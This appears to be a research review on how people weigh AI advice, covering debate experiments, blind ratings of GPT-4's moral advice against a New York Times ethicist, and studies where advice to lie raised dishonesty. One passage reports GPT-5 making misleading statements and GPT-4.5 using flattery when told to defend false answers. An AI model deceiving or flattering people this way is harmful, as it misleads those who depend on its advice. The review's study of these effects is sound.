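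People were least confident in the model's answers when its explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users could therefore benefit, without any training, if developers made their models express doubt when their hidden confidence was low.

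However, people can know when to doubt an answer without knowing a better one. On the exam questions, the matched wording did not help people give more accurate answers of their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Someone who doubts the model's answer would do better to ask another adviser than to guess.

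These models are now old, and newer ones get more exam and trivia questions right. Trusting them without checking therefore leads to fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean people have got better at noticing the errors that remain. How well people notice errors may also depend on how developers have trained a model to talk about its own uncertainty.

### Hearing both sides

A person who can't judge one AI adviser might do better with two that argue for opposite answers and point out each other's mistakes. Researchers call this debate and compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. Early experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 suggested that debate could help people reach the truth when they know less than the debaters.

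Debate can work only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an LLM disagreed with someone who could not have inferred the answer from the LLM's record. True claims persuaded people 81% of the time and false claims 71%, but nearly all of the advantage came from people who had been confident in their first answer. True claims did better by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of that answer, and by about one point among those who were 50% sure.

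People who were confident in a right answer were hard to talk out of it, but confidence did much less to keep people from abandoning a wrong one. This is encouraging for people who already know something about the subject, but less so for those who need advice most, because they are usually unsure of their answers.

Conversation also seems to be necessary for telling true answers from false ones. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message such as "The correct answer is: Down". Without feedback, these messages changed people's minds about as often when they were false as when they were true. People may need an argument, and a chance to question it, to notice the weaknesses of a false answer.

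In the fourth experiment, human advisers won people over 65% of the time with true claims and 33% of the time with false ones. The figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. People who heard both claims would side with the truth about 72% of the time with human advisers and 62% with GPT-5, according to the signal detection calculation used for the financial advice videos. The difference between humans and GPT-5 was not statistically significant, but it fits Khan's experiments, where stronger debaters weakened the truth's advantage in consultancy.

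These predictions leave out rebuttal, the main attraction of debate, because neither adviser in the calculation can answer the other. Rebuttal could raise the figures considerably if it is good, or lower them if the adviser defending the false answer is better at making the true one look foolish. Jones and colleagues call for a test of Khan's debate method on real-world factual questions like the ones they used.

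Improvements in the models could also work in either direction. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a more dangerous adviser when it is told to deceive. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up when it had to defend a false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, though this is partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused the most trouble. When defending falsehoods on comparable questions, GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

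GPT-5 used flattery in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. This may make GPT-5 easier to resist, since people were more likely to switch to an LLM's answer if it had flattered them in its first message. But this is a correlation, and the flattery may not have caused them to switch. Participants who enjoy thinking hard resisted best. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject were no harder to persuade than others.

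The daughter could set up a debate by asking one LLM to argue for a care home and another for morning visits, then asking each to criticise the other's case. One may point out a mistake in what the other says about the chance of another fall, and she can check that with the doctor. She should give little weight to which one writes better, because both will probably write well.

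## Ratings of moral advice from AI and from people

Moral questions have no answer key, unlike the question about the canoe in the swimming pool that Jones and colleagues used. So researchers have mostly compared moral advice from AI systems and from people by showing both to raters, hiding the source and asking which is better.

### Blind comparisons

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, took 20 readers' letters to "The Ethicist", a New York Times advice column. In one, a man whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month has hidden it from his spouse, a doctor who works long hours, and wonders whether to confess. The column's writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, had answered every letter in print. Terwiesch and Meincke also put the letters to GPT-4, whose training data ended well before the columns appeared. They gave it one sample of Appiah's writing to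 imitate and adjusted their instructions until its answers matched his in length and layout. GPT-4's answer to the man with the trust fund noted that his spouse might have chosen to work less, and encouraged him to tell the truth.

Some raters saw one answer to each letter and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. None of them knew that AI had written any of the answers, though some guessed.

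| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Chose GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% of 517 choices |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% of 263 choices |
| Ethics academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% of 110 choices |

GPT-4's and Appiah's answers received almost identical scores, yet online participants chose GPT-4's significantly more often. These results are compatible because one rater's 4 may be another's 6, which hides small differences that show up when the same person compares two answers side by side. The MBA students and the experts had no significant preference.

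Equal averages could also mean that the raters couldn't tell good advice from bad, since random ratings would have produced the same tie. Terwiesch and Meincke raise this objection themselves. They reply that the online participants, who had the least reason to take care, typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on the task and were the only group with a significant preference. This is good evidence that those participants were responding to something in the answers, but it doesn't show that they were responding to the quality of the advice.

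Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared GPT-4 with weaker competitors, 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. The students explained why ten acts, including robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. The researchers picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults, who didn't know that a computer had written any of the answers, compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities.

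On average, participants agreed with GPT-4 on about two more of the ten pairs than with the students. If they had always picked a side, they would have agreed with GPT-4 on roughly six pairs and with the students on four, similar to the online participants' 60%. GPT-4 led by about three pairs for intelligence and one for virtue, but had no lead for compassion.

Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = −0.64), but this statistic mainly measures how consistently participants preferred GPT-4, rather than how strongly. If every participant had preferred GPT-4 by a single pair, the effect would have been larger still. The task also involved explaining a verdict, which is easier than giving advice. Almost everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so on that question participants were mainly rating how well each answer expressed reasons they already accepted.

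In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues again used Appiah's column for comparison, this time with 900 raters, 50 dilemmas and a newer model, GPT-4o. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of these columns, which could have given it an advantage. The earlier test with GPT-4 doesn't have this problem.

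### Style and suspicion

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage to the style of its language. The original materials are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers, even though the researchers had told the model to be brief. One student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 wrote of a "violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". A rater could easily find GPT-4's answer more intelligent, though both condemn the robber for much the same reason.

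After Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair, participants identified it about 71% of the time. About 70% of participants mentioned word choice as a clue, and just as many mentioned length. They gave these explanations after learning about the computer, so the same features may not have influenced their earlier ratings.

When Terwiesch and Meincke matched the answers in style and length, GPT-4's advantage in the scores disappeared. This fits the claim about style, but they also compared GPT-4 with a professional philosopher instead of undergraduates, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. A more informative study would have an editor rewrite the students' reasons in GPT-4's prose and GPT-4's reasons in the students' prose, then ask new raters to compare them.

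People's ratings of advice also vary with who or what they believe wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants yes-or-no answers to various dilemmas, each with a short justification. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI system had written each answer, and rated how far they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human answers, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favoured the AI's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of the actual source.

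Participants agreed less with arguments they thought a machine had written, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. But the participants guessed the source themselves. Suspecting a machine may have lowered their agreement, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote an argument because they found it cold. Either explanation could account for why words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", affected both their guesses and their agreement.

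The AI answers in *A moral Turing test* came from two models older than GPT-4, and only 153 people judged them. Newer models may be harder to identify because they write better, or easier because many people now know what their writing looks like.

### Advisers with a label

Researchers have to assign a label to find out whether the label itself reduces trust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 British participants in total. In the first two, which had about 1,000 participants each, some people read advice attributed to human experts and the rest read the same advice attributed to "artificial moral advisors".

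In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and a man must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. The adviser either recommended smothering the baby for the greater good or rejected it because killing people is just wrong. Philosophers call the first kind of advice utilitarian, because utilitarianism judges acts by how much good they do overall.

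Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues and blamed people more for following their advice. In the second experiment, the difference in trust was about 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen participant who had read about a human adviser would express more trust than a randomly chosen participant who had read about an AI adviser about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

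Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less than others when the advice was to kill someone as a means of saving more people, whether the adviser was human or artificial. The pattern reversed when the death was a side effect of, for example, diverting poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Here 70% of participants agreed with the utilitarian advice and, on the whole, they trusted the utilitarian adviser more. But when Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, people trusted the utilitarian less in these cases too.

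The second experiment included a more everyday choice. A woman has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feels lonely. In this dilemma and a similar one about giving to charity, about two-thirds of participants put the people close to home first. Participants distrusted advisers who told them to think of the greater good, but this time that could have been because they disagreed with the advice.

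Many people seem to expect AI to be utilitarian. In the last experiment, 377 participants read how four unnamed advisers had responded to three versions of a dilemma about killing one colleague to save the others. Almost half thought the adviser who always recommended the killing was most likely to be AI, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. This may help explain the reaction to words like "lives" and "save" in Garcia's study.

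Of the four advisers, participants least trusted the one who rejected the killing when James had to do it but recommended it when Julie had to. This was a sensible use of the consistency test, since the name should make no difference. They most trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing. They agreed about equally with an adviser who changed his mind when the number of people it could save rose from five to 1,000, but they trusted him less. So some people may prefer a predictable moral adviser to one who responds to the facts.

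### Liking the advice and distrusting the adviser

People seem to like moral advice from AI when they don't know its source, and to distrust AI as a moral adviser when they do. Meincke and colleagues tested both reactions in one experiment. They divided 642 online participants into three groups and showed each participant five of the 20 letters to Appiah.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose AI |
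|---|---|---|
| The letter only | Whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| The letter and both answers, with labels | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The letter and both answers, without labels | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become much less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is, but they acknowledge that the two groups were asked different questions. A person can find a letter from ChatGPT more useful and still prefer to hear from a human, so the rise from 27% to 47% may be partly due to the change in wording.

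The second and third groups can be compared more directly, because both answered the same question about the same texts. The labels lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 12). With labels, participants scored Appiah's answers 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale. Without labels, GPT-4's answers scored 0.11 points higher, but the difference was not significant.

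These figures show that the two reactions are compatible. Without labels, preference for GPT-4's text over Appiah's was about four points above an even split. Adding labels lowered it by seven points, to about three below. Blind comparisons measure only the effect of the text, because readers don't know the source. Myers and Everett gave both kinds of adviser the same words, so they measured only the effect of the label. Their advisers also gave only a sentence or so of justification, which left little room for good writing to persuade anyone.

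People may also be answering different questions when they prefer an unlabelled answer, which involves judging one piece of advice, and when they decide whether to trust an adviser, which involves predicting the quality of advice they haven't seen. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), an earlier version of Garcia's research, likewise suggests that people may deny that AI can be a moral agent while finding its moral judgements persuasive.

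Myers and Everett found direct evidence of this gap. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree with him again on a different moral problem. They were less inclined to expect this after agreeing with an AI adviser, and their caution had some basis, since one piece of advice is weak evidence about an adviser.

But that is equally true of human advisers, so it doesn't justify treating the same words differently. People would need some reason to think that AI is less dependable from one case to the next. Bean and colleagues' medical trial may provide one, since two very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage led to opposite advice. But Myers and Everett's participants saw no such evidence and had to rely on what they already believed about AI.

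Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read arguments before learning their source, but recognise that this raises questions about manipulation. Delaying the source would be a fair way to get people to consider the arguments, but less fair if they had to act before learning it, because an adviser's identity can be relevant when readers can't check everything themselves.

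On four of the 20 letters, however, participants who saw the answers chose the AI less often than the first group, who hadn't seen them. These letters dealt with less emotional matters, such as whether you may move things that people have left on a beach to reserve a spot. Appiah had told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were more abstract.

### From better ratings to better advice

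None of these studies shows that AI gives better moral advice than people do. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better than Appiah's for a share s of the letters, and raters pick the better of two answers with probability r. The share of choices that go to GPT-4 will then be:

s × r + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

The online participants' figure of 60% could mean that GPT-4's advice is always better and raters recognise this 60% of the time. It could also mean that GPT-4's advice is better for 70% of the letters and raters are right 75% of the time, or that Appiah's is always better but fluent writing leads raters to choose the worse answer 60% of the time. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities without knowing how accurate the raters are, and they have no independent standard for measuring that.

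The ratings therefore reflect majority opinion. In the economics experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, people overwhelmingly chose a "Charlatan" who gave popular answers over an expert who was right more often. People could prefer an LLM's moral advice to a philosopher's for the same reason, if the LLM's advice is closer to what most people already think. It quite likely is, because developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that such training may explain GPT-4's strong scores, since it probably steers the model away from controversial statements.

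Terwiesch and Meincke also note that average ratings penalise advice that divides people. An answer that a quarter of raters score 7 and the rest score 3 averages only 4, which ranks it below a bland answer that everybody scores 5. They suggest that one piece of advice worth 1 and another worth 7 may be more useful than a single 5, because the person can ignore the bad one. This works only if the person can tell which advice is good.

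The raters had to imagine that they had written the letters, because the letters were anonymous and the researchers couldn't ask the real writers. A stranger may judge the advice more fairly than a man who hopes to be told that he can hide a trust fund, but the stranger doesn't know his marriage. The raters also had no decision to make, and nobody tracked what happened to the writers, so the ratings may not predict what people would do with the advice.

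Newspaper columnists also write for readers who will never have the problem. The sample of Appiah's writing that GPT-4 had to imitate was about parents who planned to disinherit any child who married a non-Jew. He began with what rabbis have traditionally thought about inheritance, which may have interested his readers more than the worried person who wrote to him. We can infer little from his narrow loss to GPT-4 in this format about how he would do in person, where he could ask questions. GPT-4 had to imitate a column and couldn't ask questions either, so these results may not reflect its ability as an adviser.

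### What expert raters add

Meincke and colleagues wanted experts on their panel because laypeople might miss subtle flaws in an LLM's reasoning. If GPT-4 had impressed only people who knew little about ethics, the experts should have preferred Appiah.

The experts showed no clear preference between GPT-4's answers and Appiah's, but there were too few of them to rule one out. The panel consisted of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, recruited mainly through the researchers' own networks. Only 11 of them chose between answers, by the 2026 paper's count, and six scored the answers one at a time. The paper's statistical model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 75% for the experts' preference for GPT-4, which is consistent with anything from a two-to-one preference for Appiah to a three-to-one preference for GPT-4.

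Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited a much larger panel by using looser criteria for expertise. Their 161 "experts" worked in jobs such as teaching, therapy, personal training and recruiting, and the researchers concede that they may not technically be experts. The panel read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, the researchers collected the top-voted reply, another popular reply, and new replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

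The raters, who didn't know the sources, ranked both models' replies above the top-voted human one. The gap widened when they judged which advice would do the most good over several months. When the researchers asked at the end which replies AI had written, the raters picked the LLMs' replies far more often than the human ones. A recognisable AI style doesn't always seem to put people off, at least when nobody has mentioned AI before they rate the replies.

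The experts agreed with the forum's voters about the human replies, rating the top-voted one above the other. This might mean that both groups can recognise good advice, or only that they have the same tastes. The raters also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every quality except how much the advice seemed to prioritise pleasing the person. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that progress on general tests doesn't automatically produce better advice, but the raters may simply have liked GPT-4o's manner.

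Length may have mattered again in a second experiment, with 49 similar raters. An LLM revised the top-voted human replies and was told to keep each writer's voice and message. The revised replies grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and raters ranked them best overall. When the LLM instead followed suggestions from the first panel, the replies stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may also have contained better advice, since the LLM was asked to find and fill gaps. When the question was about long-term benefit, raters ranked revised versions of GPT-4o's own replies highest.

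These results are about advice on self-discipline, and results for moral dilemmas might differ. Kumar and colleagues measured only how good the advice seemed, not whether it made anyone more disciplined. The results do make it harder to argue that LLMs impress only people with no experience of giving advice. But an expert who scores an answer 6 out of 7 is still reporting an impression. Experts could add more by naming specific faults, such as a factual error or a person whose interests the adviser overlooked, because other people could then check whether the fault is there.

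## Experiments that vary the reasons and record behind moral advice

How highly people rate moral advice may not match whether they follow it. To find out what influences them, researchers change the adviser's name, past performance or reasons, and measure how far people's judgements shift. These experiments can show whether people respond to things that ought to matter, but without a standard of correctness they can't show whether people ended up with better views.

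Landes and colleagues ran three studies of this kind with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a scale from −50 (take the higher price) to 50 (keep the promise).

### The name on the advice

For the first study, Landes and colleagues had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each side of six such dilemmas. The unselfish advice about the laptop was to keep the promise because this would strengthen the seller's relationship with the uncle. The selfish advice included uses for an extra $100 and a prediction that the uncle would understand. Each of the 189 British participants read either selfish or unselfish advice on all six dilemmas. The researchers told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields,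 who holds a PhD in philosophy".

Participants who read selfish advice answered about 14 points more selfishly than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was unselfish, as more trustworthy. But attributing the advice to him didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

The study was too small to establish that the advice was equally persuasive under both labels. The effect of the advice differed by about 2 points between the labels, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other, which is wide compared with the whole effect of about 14 points.

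Other experiments make the conclusion more plausible. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after OpenAI released it in 2022, using several wordings and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant then read one of these answers and judged a trolley dilemma.

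People were more likely to accept the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. The advice reversed the majority verdict on whether to push a stranger off a bridge. It had almost the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. The adviser seemed to have more influence in the bridge case, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

About 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. Since the researchers had assigned the advice at random, many people must have been wrong about its effect on them. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

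ChatGPT's contradictory answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from one very early version. The findings about people may still hold, but they rest on only 767 of the 1,851 participants. As planned, Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who couldn't correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had barely read the advice were probably less influenced by it, so the effect on the full group may well have been smaller.

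Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, built on this work with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's, though it didn't affect every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially hard to change.

In the doctoral thesis *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) also found AI and human advice about equally persuasive in four studies. In one, participants received advice from an AI system and a person at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants relied on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, rather than on who gave it.

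Together, these studies suggest that labeling moral advice as coming from an AI has little effect on how far people follow it. This is compatible with Myers and Everett's finding that people trust AI moral advisers less, because someone who wouldn't choose to consult an AI system may still be influenced by its advice after reading it.

### The adviser's record

People might care more about how an adviser has performed than about whether it is human. In their second study, Landes and colleagues gave 490 people a chance to form an opinion of an adviser called AdviceAI:

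1. Participants gave their opinion on the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car, along with five other dilemmas.
2. They asked AdviceAI two questions of their own about problems people might face, and rated its replies.
3. They read its advice on one of the five other dilemmas.
4. They read its advice about the laptop or the car, which was the same text as in the first study, and gave their opinion on that dilemma again.

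AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to be either very useful or useless until the last step. When one participant asked the useless version what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant.

Participants could easily tell the two versions apart. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the useful adviser's advice at 38.0 and the useless adviser's at −33.4. The table shows how far their opinions then moved on the laptop or the car, calculated from the paper's statistical model. Positive numbers are moves towards the unselfish choice.

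| | After unselfish advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful adviser | +6 | −18 |
| Useless adviser | +11 | −18 |

This null result rules out a large effect of the record in the expected direction, but it doesn't prove that the record had no effect. Selfish and unselfish advice moved opinions 24 points apart when the adviser had been useful, and 29 points apart when it had been useless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in the useless adviser's favour to about 5 points against it. A bad record could therefore have taken away about a fifth of the adviser's influence, but not most of it. Advice may generally move people less than it did here, because the researchers chose two dilemmas on which it had worked in the first study.

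Participants may have been reasonable to ignore this record. If a calculator sometimes shows an error message instead of an answer, you can still trust the numbers it does show. Similarly, if an adviser's bad advice is always obviously bad, you can rely on the rest of its advice as much as on anyone else's. Participants may have seen that the final advice contained no dancing or potted plants and concluded that AdviceAI was now working properly. Their ratings of the useless adviser's quality fit this explanation, rising from −33.4 to 0.6 after the final advice.

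A record should matter much more when the adviser's mistakes look like good advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI assistant that had argued plausibly for wrong answers lost influence once people learned the right ones. Researchers can't give people the same feedback about the laptop, but they could give an adviser a record of plausible moral arguments whose mistakes become obvious once someone points them out.

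### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

If people don't judge advice by the adviser's name or record, perhaps they weigh the reasons given for it. Landes and colleagues tested this in their third study, with 663 people. Everyone used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice with one of three kinds of support.

Some people read the same reasons as before. Others read a bare recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to match the length. The rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

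| Reasons for the selfish choice | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Good | about 10 points towards it |
| None | 7 points towards it |
| Absurd | 7 points away from it |

The figure for good reasons is calculated from averages in the paper. The difference between good reasons and none was not statistically significant, although people who read the good reasons were more likely to say these had made them rethink. Like Krügel's participants, most people said the advice hadn't affected their answer.

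Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice when it "seems good enough". People check the advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, defer to it without really considering the reasons. They often treat computer code or a routine email from an LLM the same way, checking only that it looks good enough to try. The researchers think moral questions deserve more care, partly because people who defer don't develop their own moral understanding.

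Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, independently reached a similar result with 1,269 people. Participants read advice about sacrificing one person to save others, with or without a short justification. They were no more willing to accept the advice when it included a justification, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or from a moral adviser.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone who finds both options terrible may be glad to have the choice made for them, whatever reasons the advice gives. Ikeda found some support for this. People with a greater fear of making wrong decisions were more influenced by both experts and ChatGPT, while trust in AI made no difference. The explanation fits the trolley dilemmas better than the laptop dilemma, since few people find it agonising to choose between a promise and $100.

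*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested whether people respond more to arguments on some dilemmas than on others. An LLM argued against each participant's verdict on the trolley problem. According to one well-known theory, people rely more on reasoning when they decide whether to switch the trolley, and more on emotion when they decide whether to push someone. The researchers therefore expected arguments to change more minds about the switch, but the share of participants who reversed their verdict didn't differ significantly between the two cases.

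### Testing the "good enough" explanation

The third laptop study gives weaker evidence against an effect of good reasons than its headline result suggests. Advice with good reasons moved people about 3 points further than advice with no reasons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point less to 7 points more. At the upper end of that interval, advice with good reasons would have twice the effect of a bare recommendation. The study had about 220 people in each group, but would have needed more than 800 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

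The "good" reasons may also have been poor. In the first study, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at an average of 39 out of 100 across the six dilemmas, compared with 79 for the unselfish advice. GPT-4o's argument for selling the laptop online focuses on the money and never mentions the promise. Participants already knew that $300 is more than $200, so the argument gave a careful reader little reason to be swayed further. The result could mean that people ignore reasons, or that they noticed these reasons were weak.

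It is harder to explain why a bare recommendation moved people if they were weighing reasons. Some may have deferred to it. Others may have changed their minds because they had to answer twice, or because the retelling ended with the $300 offer and drew their attention to it. The researchers could separate these explanations by having another group read the retelling without a recommendation.

"Defer" may also overstate what most participants did. Across the groups with good reasons or none, the average opinion fell from 25.3 to 16.9, which is still on the side of keeping the promise. If we count the selfish advice as a recommendation of −50, the weight of advice was roughly 8.4 ÷ 75.3, or 0.11, far below the average of about 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general.

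All the advice in this study was to act selfishly, so the study can't show whether reasons matter more when an adviser asks people to give something up. They might, since a seller hardly needs an argument for taking an extra $100 but may well want one for turning it down.

Absurd reasons had the clearest effect. They pushed people toward the opposite of the advice, which Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted. This reaction was sensible if people assumed that an adviser with a better argument would have used it. It is also good evidence that people read the reasons, at least closely enough to notice absurdities such as a sentient laptop. But hardly anyone could miss these absurdities, so we can't infer much from this about how people react to ordinary bad reasons.

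A check that catches only absurd advice isn't much use. Suppose someone receives 60 good and 40 bad pieces of advice, and two of the bad ones are absurd. Rejecting those two raises the share of good advice from 60% to only about 61%. The researchers had to instruct GPT-4o to write absurdly, so people who ask an LLM for advice in the ordinary way may rarely see anything the check would catch.

Landes and colleagues suspect that if people don't take in the reasons, the advice may also have only a brief effect, but they didn't measure how long it lasted. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that was trying to change their judgements, and other scenarios with one that wasn't. Only the first chatbot shifted their views, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Landes and colleagues could still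 be right about the laptop advice, because a conversation gives people more chance to absorb reasons than four sentences on a screen.

### Advice to lie for money

People who judge an imaginary laptop sale lose nothing by being careless. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, an early version of a paper published in 2024, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) let people earn money by lying. In the main experiment, 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning 50p for each point they reported, up to £3 for a six. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average in a group shows that some of its members lied.

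Before rolling, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to lie. Other participants had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, an open-source language model, had generated the rest after the researchers trained it on human-written examples. Some readers knew whether their text came from a person or an algorithm. The table covers the others, who knew only that the two were equally likely.

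| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 17% |
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| To be honest, from AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| To lie, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 39% |

People followed the advice to lie but not the advice to be honest. Without advice, about 5% of those who didn't roll a six falsely claimed one, assuming everyone who rolled a six reported it. This rose to about 19% after advice to lie from AI and 27% after the same advice from a person, though the difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant.

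Knowing the source didn't change people's behaviour either. After AI advice to lie, people reported an average of 4.59 if they didn't know that an algorithm had written the advice and 4.61 if they did. Those who didn't know guessed the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

Advice to be honest may have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect. The confidence interval is consistent with AI advice having lowered the average report by up to about 0.28, more than half of the excess that appeared without advice. But advice to be honest clearly had less effect than advice to lie.

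This asymmetry is hard to explain by deference alone, because someone who follows any advice that seems good enough should follow sensible advice to be honest as readily as advice to lie. Leib and colleagues think people tempted to break a rule look for a justification and can find one in advice. After reading advice to lie, participants rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100, compared with 28 after honest advice), more common and more appropriate. But on average they still held themselves more responsible than the adviser, answering 28 on a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 ("The advisor is fully responsible").

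Advice to lie may also have been more informative than advice to be honest. People already know that reporting a false number is dishonest, so a reminder adds little, but hearing someone recommend it may suggest that other participants are doing it too.

This experiment comes closer than the others to having an agreed standard for good advice, because most people think it is wrong to lie for money. By that standard, people followed bad advice and ignored good advice. The temptation was small, though, since only one participant in ten received the money from the die task, which made reporting a six after rolling a one worth 25p on average. Some people may have seen the lie as a harmless part of a game, and they might be harder to persuade to deceive someone they know.

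Bad advice can also make others more lenient. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished those who had received selfish advice less than those who had received no advice, and punished those who had ignored unselfish advice more. Evaluators held people more responsible for following selfish advice from AI than from a person, but punished both groups about equally.

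In Wolff's study of everyday dilemmas, both selfish and unselfish advice changed people's decisions. When the choice was whether to sacrifice someone, advice based on moral rules reliably changed decisions, while advice to do the most good had little effect. However, participants were deciding about written cases. Together with the die experiment, these results suggest that advice can more easily persuade people that someone should make a sacrifice than persuade them to make one themselves.

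### Reasons with a subtle flaw

None of these experiments compared sound moral reasons with plausible ones that contain a subtle flaw. An adviser might tell the seller, "Your uncle would let you out of the deal if you asked, so you don't need to ask him." That sounds considerate, but the uncle hasn't released the seller from the deal just because he would if asked. Many people who missed this flaw would probably recognize it once someone pointed it out, whatever they think about promises in general.

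GPT-4o's "good" reasons already included something similar, since it predicted that the uncle would understand. But the researchers didn't compare this with a better argument for the same choice, so we can't tell whether anyone noticed the weakness.

In a direct test, researchers would give everyone the same recommendation and vary only whether its reasons were sound, subtly flawed or missing. If the flawed reasons persuaded people as much as the sound ones, that would support the idea that people look only for obvious faults. If the flawed reasons were less persuasive, people must be judging the arguments to some extent. The researchers could then point out the flaw and see whether those who had accepted the argument changed their minds.

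Jones and colleagues found that when people were unsure of their own answer to a factual question, false claims from an LLM persuaded them almost as often as true ones. Bad moral reasons may likewise persuade people almost as often as good ones, especially when people consult an LLM because they don't know what to think.

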